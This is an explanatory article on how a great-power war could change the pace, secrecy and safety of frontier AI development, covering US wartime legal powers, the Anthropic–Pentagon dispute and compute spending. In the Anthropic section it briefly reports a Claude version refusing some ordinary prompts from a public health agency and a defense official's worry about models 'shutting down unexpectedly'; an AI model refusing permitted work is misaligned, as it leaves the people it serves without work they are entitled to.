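# How a great-power war would change the pace and safety of AI development

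## The argument that a great-power war would make AI more dangerous

Some researchers who study humanity's long-term future argue that, besides killing people and wrecking economies, a war between the world's strongest states would do harm by changing how people build artificial intelligence (AI). The argument, assembled from several writers, is that governments at war would take over the most advanced AI work, rush it, test it less and hide it from outsiders. If AI becomes as powerful as many of its developers expect, the effects of mistakes made in those few years could outlast the war.

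Versions of the argument go back at least to 2018. The evidence is indirect, because no great powers have fought each other since advanced AI was developed.

### Great powers, frontier AI and existential risk

A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals. There is no official list. Brian Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, counted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Stephen Clare (2022), writing as poppinfresh in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, counted the United States, China, Russia and India.

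For AI, the list can be narrowed mainly to the United States, China and Russia. The United States and China lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them). Russia does not, but it has a large nuclear arsenal and has repeatedly used force beyond its borders. Stefan Schubert pointed out in a reply to Clare's post that if most of the danger comes from future technology, today's nuclear arsenals matter less and the states likely to build that technology matter more. By that reasoning, a war between the United States and China is the central case.

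Developers need compute, or processing power, to train and run frontier models, and most of it comes from specialized chips. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It may come slowly or not at all. But in a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasters now expect this within a decade.

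Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* defines an existential risk as an event that would cause human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization or a complete halt in growth and progress. (Founders Pledge is a charity that advises donors; Clare wrote the report there.) An existential risk factor raises the chance of such an event by making other dangers worse.

### Three grades of wartime conditions

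Wartime conditions are the pressures and legal powers that come with war, and they vary in degree. In a tense rivalry, states arm and plan for war without fighting one, as the United States and China do in 2026.

In a limited war, a great power fights with only part of its economy and for aims short of defeating another great power outright. Russia began such a war when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Great power conflict*, Clare's later profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people killed or wounded at about a million. The United States took part by arming Ukraine.

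In a full mobilization, a state devotes most of its economy to fighting another great power. At the height of World War II, about 75 percent of the German and Soviet economies went to the war effort, according to figures Clare takes from the historian Mark Harrison. When Clare wrote in 2022, every great power spent less than 10 percent of its national income on its armed forces.

The grades matter because evidence about one does not always apply to another. Limited wars are common, so they supply most of the recent evidence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. The argument about AI depends most on what would happen under full mobilization, and the best examples of that are eighty years old.

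### Why a war that humanity survives could still matter

World War II killed about 75 million people, or 3 percent of everyone alive. Clare calculates that a war would have to be roughly thirty times worse to cause extinction. The world wars barely show in a graph of world population. If we consider only the effect on population, even a dreadful war is a disaster from which humanity recovers.

Tse answered that great-power war could raise the chance of several different catastrophes, including one involving AI, much as smoking raises the rates of many diseases. Wars tend to speed up technology, often with public money, and they make governments more willing to take risks to get a technology first. If that happened with advanced AI, developers might give up safety research for speed. Tse's historical example was India, which developed a nuclear weapons program after its 1962 war with China.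 This is a fair example of a short war changing a government's appetite for risk, but it is weak evidence that war speeds up technology, because India did not test a nuclear device until 1974.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord took up the same comparison in *The Precipice* (2020). In an interview that year, Ord explained that global health specialists count illness by disease, but also ask how much of it would vanish if nobody smoked. Applying the same approach to war, Ord guessed that this century's existential risk would be as much as a tenth lower if great powers were certain not to fight. Nobody has measured this figure, and it combines the risk from AI with the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and everything else.

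Clare separated three pathways from great-power rivalry to permanent catastrophe:

- Tension worsens other risks. Hostile governments cooperate less and put money into dangerous weapons, even if they never fight.
- War is itself the catastrophe, through nuclear weapons or through something worse that nobody has yet invented.
- War combines with another risk. Humanity survives the fighting, but in a weakened state, or under a victor able to fix its own values in place for good.

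In the later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare reframed the danger after a war in terms of institutions. Even a war no bigger than World War II could change which countries and values dominate, at a time when transformative AI might make the result permanent. Clare adds that such changes can also be for the better, as when a wave of democratization followed World War II. The profile gives about a one in three chance of a great-power war before 2050.

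The argument about AI extends Clare's point about tension to war itself. If fear of war makes leaders gamble on new technology and neglect safety, actual fighting ought to push them further. This inference is reasonable, but the supporting examples come mostly from the Cold War, when the two sides never met in open war. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing a treaty against them in 1972. These examples show what rivalry can lead to, but not how much a war would add.

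### The five premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Governments at war take control of frontier AI.
2. Development speeds up.
3. Safety norms weaken.
4. Secrecy spreads.
5. These changes last beyond the war, or do irreversible harm before they end.

State control means government power to decide what an AI developer builds, whom it serves and what it releases, whoever owns the company. Nationalization, where the government owns the company or its assets, is only the strongest form. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with specialists, suggests that the US government may seek more control as it becomes aware of what AI means for national security, and that it could get much the same result as nationalization without taking ownership. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as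 a capable person.)

The usual examples of how war or rivalry affects technology, such as atomic bombs and biological weapons, come from government programs, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. Tse noted this difference in 2018. If companies stay in charge of AI development during a war, the older cases are a poorer guide to what would happen.

Pace here means how fast frontier AI capabilities grow. Rapid military adoption of AI would not by itself show that development had sped up, because armed forces can adopt existing models while the frontier stands still. Faster development matters for safety because, as Rendall and colleagues argue, a race leaves less time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

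Safety norms are the tests, release conditions and outside checks that people expect of AI developers and users, whether or not the law requires them. Kempkey and colleagues describe how smaller wars could weaken these norms. Time and resources run short, and leaders come to fear defeat more than a misbehaving system. If safety measures would reduce speed or capability, they accept a less safe system. But safety measures might reduce speed and capability very little, and commanders might insist on systems whose behavior they can predict, because failure in battle does so much harm. Kempkey and colleagues call the connection between war and loss of control over AI the most speculative part of their study.

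Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* lists secretive bureaucracies, racing and paranoia among the products of competition between great powers. One reason to worry about secrecy, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that the public cannot properly debate the risks of work it cannot see.

Safety norms could weaken even if war slowed AI development. If fighting cut off the supply of chips, for example, developers would train fewer new models, but armed forces might still use existing models for jobs nobody had tested them for.

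State control could count against the claim that safety would suffer. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* raises the possibility that the private sector can't keep very powerful AI safe and secure. A government in charge could order tests that a company racing its competitors would skip, and could stop the companies under its authority from racing one another. It could just as well order them to drop the tests, and its choice would depend on what it feared most.

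The long-term argument requires either that transformative AI arrives during the war or, if it is still decades away when the war ends, that weak norms and secret programs survive into peacetime. Otherwise, the harm would last only a few years. The argument also needs only one working channel of harm, whether haste, weaker safety or secrecy, so disproving one of them would not refute it.

### Doubts among the argument's own authors

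Clare was least sure about the part of the account that bears most directly on AI. The 2022 post included a numerical model that multiplied the probabilities along each route from war to catastrophe. Clare left out the tension pathway because how tension works was too uncertain for a model to be useful. More than 99 percent of the risk in the model came from future weapons. The model therefore covers the hasty use of new weapons in battle, some of which might rely on AI. It does not estimate the chance that hostile governments would develop AI less carefully, so its total excludes that risk.

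Clare allowed that greater tension between states could even make the world safer on balance. Frightened states also invest in defensive technology, which could guard against accidents as well as attacks. In AI, a military that fears enemy hackers might pay for research on models that resist manipulation. Clare also argued that a divided world tries different policies, so one bad policy is less likely to fail everywhere at once. Covid-19, for example, could have been worse if every country had handled it the same way. Several academics whom Clare consulted disliked the model for a different reason. It had no feedback loops, even though new weapons can raise or lower tension.

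Founders Pledge reached a similar view of competition over technology. It judged that most of the effects probably raise the risk of catastrophe, though their size is uncertain, and in some cases so is whether they raise or lower the risk. Clare was more confident by the time of the 80,000 Hours profile, which lists dangerous technological development among the effects of war that seem plainly bad, but the evidence had not strengthened to the same degree. In a note to the profile, Clare concedes that it is hard to say how much safer technology would be if great powers cooperated. The note's main example is the postwar idea that the United States might hand its atomic bombs to the United Nations, which governments discussed seriously but never carried out.

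Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War* criticizes the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of concern for the long-term future, for giving too little attention to war except when it is between great powers. War kills and maims people and makes others refugees, and preparing for it costs more than $2 trillion a year. The argument about AI is consistent with this, because it concerns what a war would do in addition to those harms. If that addition proved small, the ordinary reasons for preventing the war would be as strong as before.

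### War compared with the peace of 2026

MacAskill, whom Founders Pledge quotes, wrote that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with "a hot or cold war between great powers". For AI, the effects of hot and cold war should be considered separately. Great powers are already in a rivalry short of war, so war should be compared with a peace like that of 2026, which is tense and in which AI is already developing fast. Comparing war with a calmer period, such as the years after the Soviet Union fell, would wrongly attribute to it the effects that rivalry had before the war began.

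Even without a war, international rivalry has led people to argue for faster AI development and less regulation. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the wartime Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and disputes the claim that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safety measures. Vice President Vance argued in Paris that only American leadership in AI could protect American AI, and Google told the government that national security called for a "pro-innovation approach".

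The US has also removed an AI safety rule without a war. Executive Order 14110 required companies training large models to share safety test results with the US government, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI.

Companies, like states, are racing to develop AI. According to Ord's *The Precipice Revisited*, a contest between a few AI laboratories drew in the world's largest corporations in 2023. AI agents that write code now play a crucial part in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues see this as a possible early sign of AI speeding up its own development. Both developments make the extra effect of a war hard to isolate. Kempkey and colleagues, writing about smaller wars, are uncertain whether conflict would create more pressure to hurry than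 ordinary competition in AI will.

Still, a war could make conditions much worse than they are in 2026. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has let the chipmaker Nvidia ship its H200 model to China under certain conditions. A war between the two countries would presumably end those sales, and it could give China a reason to race.

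## How far a government at war would take control of AI companies

The argument's first premise is that governments at war take control of frontier AI, but the degree of control can vary. In the United States, the government's legal authority for most steps short of a takeover comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it direct industry for national defense.

| Step | What it would mean for an AI company | US legal basis |
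|---|---|---|
| Contract | The military buys access to a model on agreed terms | Ordinary procurement law |
| Required reporting | The company must disclose its training runs and test results | Defense Production Act, Title VII |
| Priority order | The company must fill a government contract before its other work | Title I |
| Directed allocation | Officials decide who gets chips, electricity or computing time | Title I; for electricity, also the Federal Power Act |
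| Compelled change | The company must alter its product, or the terms on which it supplies it | Title I, but lawyers disagree |
| Temporary seizure | Officials run the company or its facilities for a time | An act of Congress |
| Ownership | The government holds the company or its assets | A negotiated purchase or an act of Congress |

A government need not take these steps in order, and a later step does not always bring more control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. But a minority stake gives officials less say over what a company makes next month than a priority order would.

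### What US law allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles, or parts, remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the law's powers to compel companies. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that a priority order puts the government at the front of the queue for something a company already sells. The armed forces routinely use such orders, including for software. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it is able to fulfill, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to ration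 aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. The government has barely used that power since, so its limits are largely untested.

For AI, allocation could mean sending advanced chips to military data centers before commercial ones. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that there is no less disruptive way to meet military needs. That finding would be easy to make if a war cut off chips from Taiwan. A paper on using the Act for AI, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested keeping allocation for emergencies, such as a conflict or a rival's breakthrough in AI.

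Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay companies for new production instead of ordering it. The government can use loans, grants and purchase commitments, and the new production could include chip plants. Title VII lets officials demand information from companies and block certain transactions. President Biden used the power to demand information in Executive Order 14110, but that power does not let officials stop a release or change a model.

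The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, as it has done at least 53 times. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again for some weeks in late 2025.

While the Act is in force, presidents interpret "national defense" broadly. In June 2026 President Trump used the Act to rebuild weapon stocks depleted by war with Iran (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026). In October he declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defense (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that administrations of both parties have used this ever wider definition to subsidize favored industries. A president who can apply the Act to oil during a limited war would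 have little trouble applying it to AI during a war with China.

None of the remaining titles lets the government take over a company. The original Act allowed the government to requisition equipment and supplies, as Bell recounts in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, but Congress let that title lapse.

The Supreme Court set the main limit on seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. He relied on the president's general powers, not on a statute. In early June the Court ruled against the seizure, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it. In a separate opinion that later courts have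 often followed, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

*Youngstown* would bar a president from seizing an AI company without authority from Congress, but it would not prevent a seizure that Congress had authorized, like the takeovers of railroads and telephone companies in World War I. In a full mobilization, Congress would probably pass whatever law the president asked for, though the president might not need a new one. A provision dating from 1916 already lets the president order supplies from manufacturers when war has begun or is imminent, and take possession of plants whose owners refuse. A chip factory would clearly count as a plant, but a company that trains AI models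 might not.

Any seizure would also cost money, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Permanent ownership would cost an enormous amount, since several leading AI developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had supplied US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute.

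Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

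In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which covered autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that its AI model, Claude, was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

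On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he warned, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Both Rozenshtein and the judge in the case, Rita Lin, saw a contradiction, since the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

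Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. By early March, he had designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

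Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one in March and struck it down on August 27. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and gone beyond what the law on supply-chain risks allows. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

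On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate a company that refused to allow these uses. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

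Judge Lin had found that Anthropic has no access to its models once they run on national security systems. That does not fully answer the appeals court's concern, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task without any outside interference. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. But the Pentagon used a special version with fewer restrictions, and Lin's order records only praise from government customers for Claude's performance.

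Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

In this dispute, a government not yet in a great-power war was willing to do serious damage to a leading AI company over two contract terms. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But excluding a company doesn't give the government its product. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because, as Hegseth told the company, it had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Competition between companies gave the Pentagon much of what it wanted without a compulsory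 order. By late February, Rozenshtein wrote, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

The government did not give up Anthropic's technology altogether. The Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with the company immediately after the designations. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. By August officials were discussing uses for the model.

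Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could also make other contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the next company to give up a usage limit may not disclose it publicly.

### If a company refused in wartime

If a company with clearly the best available model refused to lift a usage limit during a war with China, the Pentagon could no longer do without the company and would have to compel it to comply.

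A priority order might not be enough to get a model without its usage limits, because regulations let a company reject such an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The allocation power would serve the government better, because the president can attach conditions to an allocation. Government lawyers would argue that the model without the usage limit is the same product on different terms. The company would reply that the limit is part of the service, so the government is ordering something the company does not sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks that either side could win but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favors the government. If the limit exists only in a contract, as Anthropic's did, the government's case is stronger, because lifting the limit takes no engineering.

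An order to retrain a model to do things its developer had trained it to refuse would have a weaker legal basis. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Defense Production Act does not clearly let the government demand products that a company does not make. Courts have also been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a judge in New York refused in one of those cases. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI was relying on a law that gave it much less power to compel than the Act would. An AI company could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects, though courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

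Few companies would wait for a final judgment before complying. Anyone who willfully disobeys an order under Title I can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but the threat of prison would worry its executives. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can grant such requests within days, and *Youngstown* took less than two months from seizure to final ruling. But judges tend to defer to the government in wartime, and Truman lost during a limited war that most Americans followed from a distance. In a war for national survival, a company would probably give way on a contractual limit before any court had ruled.

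The government would find it harder to compel the company's engineers than the company itself. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets officials order a company to do work, but it excludes contracts of employment, so they cannot use it to make researchers stay. If the model had a limit on its use built in, and the people who knew how to remove it resigned, the government would need to find others who could.

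### One government project or many controls

The best-known forecast of a takeover is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that once officials understood that superintelligence would decide military dominance, they would not leave it to start-ups, whose security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. The few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure location.

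At the end of 2026, no such project exists. The leading American labs are still private and competing with one another, and Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models and instead, according to the Cairo Review, created a voluntary 30-day arrangement for developers to give the government access to new models before release.

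Other developments fit the forecast better. Frontier models run on classified networks, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. In June the government temporarily restricted access to one of Anthropic's models. President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading labs. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed either, and his forecast allows for a looser arrangement than the name "project" suggests. He wrote that the government might work through defense contracts and a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies, without owning them, so the forecast could come true without an announcement.

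Some AI governance researchers predict soft nationalization rather than a single project. The government would add separate controls as its worries grew, such as reporting rules, limits on customers, security clearances for staff, and a say over how companies use their compute. They think it would take full ownership only as a last resort. Much frontier AI work happens inside companies such as Google, which have built their business plans around it, so separating the labs would damage firms the US economy depends on. Shareholders would fight a takeover in court, and US policymakers have long preferred private competition to state management. Most importantly, the government may want control only over the uses that affect national security, and it can get that without running the rest of the business.

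War would weaken most of these objections. If officials believed that superintelligence was close and would decide the war, they would probably find a way past lawsuits and falling share prices. The objection about ownership would still hold, because a wartime government with priority orders, control over chips and an office inside each lab would gain little from owning the shares. The forecasts therefore differ more about whether the government would merge the labs into one program than about how much control it would have.

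People also disagree about government ownership of AI companies for reasons that have little to do with war. In June 2026, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed state control as a recurring and mistaken response to new technology. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called for a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that AI is too dangerous to leave to a few very rich owners. A government that wanted to nationalize AI companies during a war might therefore already have some support.

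The Cairo Review describes how soft control could harden in stages. The government begins by seeking visibility, through reporting and testing. Next, it makes some training runs and releases depend on its permission. It then brings the labs into its own operations, with classified development, priority access to chips and power, and government direction of part of their capacity. It would seriously consider a formal takeover only if all of this failed, or after a crisis. Four triggers could move Washington to the stage of operational integration or beyond:

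- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance in hacking, biology or the ability to do AI research by itself.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for targeting, logistics or cyber operations, and demand guaranteed access and the right to override a developer's limits.
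- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has joined frontier models to its military in a way that threatens the US lead.

War is not on the list, but a war with China would almost certainly create the military dependence and could easily cause the shock. The first trigger partly occurred in peacetime, when Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. According to the Cairo Review, a developer that makes such a judgment has already accepted the main premise behind state control.

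### China

The Chinese government can direct AI companies without seizing them, which the Cairo Review calls state steering. Officials can act through Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute, or by pairing a private lab with a state-owned enterprise. Required reporting and conditional permission are routine in China in peacetime, while Washington was still improvising them in 2026. War would therefore change the legal position of Chinese labs less than that of American ones.

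State ownership could even be a disadvantage. The best Chinese labs depend on elite engineers, open research networks and the freedom to try things quickly. If the state seized a lab, and its researchers left or spent their time reporting to officials, the lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talent and supporting private firms, which suggests that Beijing is aware of this risk.

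The Cairo Review expects Beijing to take harder measures if there were a crisis over Taiwan, a military confrontation with the United States, or sanctions that threatened access to compute. Beijing might also act if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, a model caused a serious safety or political incident, labs moved their computing abroad, or American developers crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licensing, mandatory access and direct instructions. It would formally seize a company only if those measures failed or the company became both central and unmanageable.

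The same article finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American labs openly supply the Pentagon. Chinese analysts have taken the Anthropic dispute as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its security demands. Many American analysts assume that Chinese labs are already effectively state-owned. Even before a war, each government could therefore tighten control because it believes the other already has.

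Fear of losing researchers would probably restrain the US government too, at least in peacetime, when an unhappy researcher can join a competitor or start a company. In a full mobilization, researchers would have fewer places to go, because every large American lab would be under similar orders and moving to a rival power would mean helping the enemy. Some researchers who object to military work in 2026 would volunteer for it after an attack, as many physicists did in World War II. Labs may also come to need their researchers less. Anthropic argued in a June 2026 essay that AI models are getting closer to improving themselves without human help.

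Even in wartime, a takeover could lead researchers to leave the field, or to stay and put in less effort. Many researchers at American labs were born abroad, a good number of them in China, and in a war with China the government might remove some of them as security risks. A US government that wanted results quickly would have good reason to leave companies, managers and salaries in place and exercise control through contracts and orders.

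## How war could speed up AI development

A government with that much influence over AI companies could use it to make AI advance faster, or only to make more use of existing AI. People often conflate three things when they argue about war and technology: frontier research, which produces more capable models; hardware production, meaning chips, data centers and the electricity to run them; and military adoption. Transformative AI comes sooner only if research or hardware production speeds up. Military adoption contributes only to the extent that developers spend the income from it on research.

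World War II sped up both research and production. The atomic bomb required research, because in 1939 nobody knew how to make one. Penicillin was more a problem of production. Alexander Fleming had discovered it in 1928, and a wartime effort made enough of it to treat Allied troops by 1944.

### What a wartime government could add

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had both the public money and the willingness to take risks that Tse described. So did the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency that paid universities and companies to do war research. People who want to copy the wartime model usually cite the Manhattan Project, but the economists Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that OSRD started and managed the broader effort, in which atomic fission was one program among dozens.

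The US government began funding uranium research in 1940 with $6,000. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, which no company would have risked on a weapon with one possible customer. Frontier AI already has investors, so public money would make the most difference where they won't invest, for instance by paying for chip plants before anyone has promised to buy the chips. If the outbreak of war scared investors away, some of the public money would only replace theirs.

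A government with enough money can also fund rival approaches at the same time instead of waiting to see which one works. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material and two bomb designs. In the summer of 1944, physicists at Los Alamos concluded that the simpler design would not work with plutonium, but a group there had already been studying the other design for more than a year. Competing AI labs already try different methods, and a government that merged them could lose that variety. Cost would also tempt officials to back a single method. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises by a factor of 3.5 each year.

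In wartime, officials could override planning and environmental rules. In the fall of 1942 the army took about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for the plants at Oak Ridge and gave some families only weeks to leave. At Hanford, in Washington State, engineers built the first full-scale plutonium reactor in about a year. Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Waiving permits would remove only one source of delay, because builders would still have to wait for transformers, turbines and chips.

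Pooling existing chips and trade secrets would be much faster than building new capacity. When copper ran short, the Manhattan Project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for its magnet windings. With government encouragement, rival drug companies shared what they had learned about making penicillin. AI labs have secrets of similar value. Anthropic removed evidence that it said "could accelerate other AI developers" from the evaluation group METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If Anthropic is right, an order to share would speed up its competitors, and it would also speed up Anthropic wherever they knew something Anthropic did not.

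Governments at war also tolerate waste. The Manhattan Project began building an enormous plant to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion before anyone had made a satisfactory version of the porous barrier the process depended on. Another enrichment plant ran for only about a year. A government at war could likewise order data centers before knowing which chips would fill them, or pay for a huge training run that would probably fail. AI companies take large risks too, but they answer to lenders and shareholders, and a big enough loss could bankrupt them.

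### Spending in 1944 and 2026

In 1944, its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Private spending on AI in 2026 is far above that. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion that year, much of it for AI, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital spending worldwide at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to 3 percent of US GDP.

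These totals are a poor comparison for spending on a single weapons project, because much of the money buys chips used to serve customers or choose advertisements. One lab's compute budget is a closer comparison. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

| Spending | Amount in the year | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
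| Manhattan Project, 1944 | About $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | About 0.15% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | About 2.2% |
| AI capital spending worldwide, 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion | About 3% |

The AI industry as a whole spends a far larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did, but OpenAI alone does not. A government project that matched the Manhattan Project's share would spend about $130 billion a year, more than two and a half times OpenAI's compute budget.

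AI spending could rise further, but how much depends on the scale of the war. In 1944 the United States devoted about 40 percent of its GDP to the war. Under a mobilization like that, Congress could pay for several times as much AI investment as companies make in 2026, though AI would compete with ships and ammunition for electricity, engineers and builders. In a limited war, Congress would probably add much less. Epoch AI notes that capital spending already uses up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, so companies have less room than governments to spend more.

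More money cannot immediately increase the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year. In October, Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast by $5 billion because, according to Fitzgerald, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In the first months of a war, extra public money would therefore mostly raise prices or move chips from one user to another.

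### What a sudden gain in compute is worth

Moving chips between users could still help frontier AI considerably. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. By its rough figures, the five together had three to four times as much compute as OpenAI. A government that pooled their chips might therefore be able to train a model with about three times as much compute as OpenAI could use alone. The gain might be smaller, because the chips are in many places and the armed forces would need some of them to run existing models.

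How many years such a gain is worth depends on how fast compute was already growing. If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a one-time increase by a factor *k* is worth *t* years, where *g* to the power *t* equals *k*, so *t* = ln *k* / ln *g*. With fourfold annual growth, a tripling is worth ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.8 years of progress. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute was growing fivefold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

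| Yearly growth in training compute | Value of a one-time tripling |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.20 years (about 14 months) |
| 4 times | 0.79 years (about 10 months) |
| 5 times | 0.68 years (about 8 months) |
| 6 times | 0.61 years (about 7 months) |

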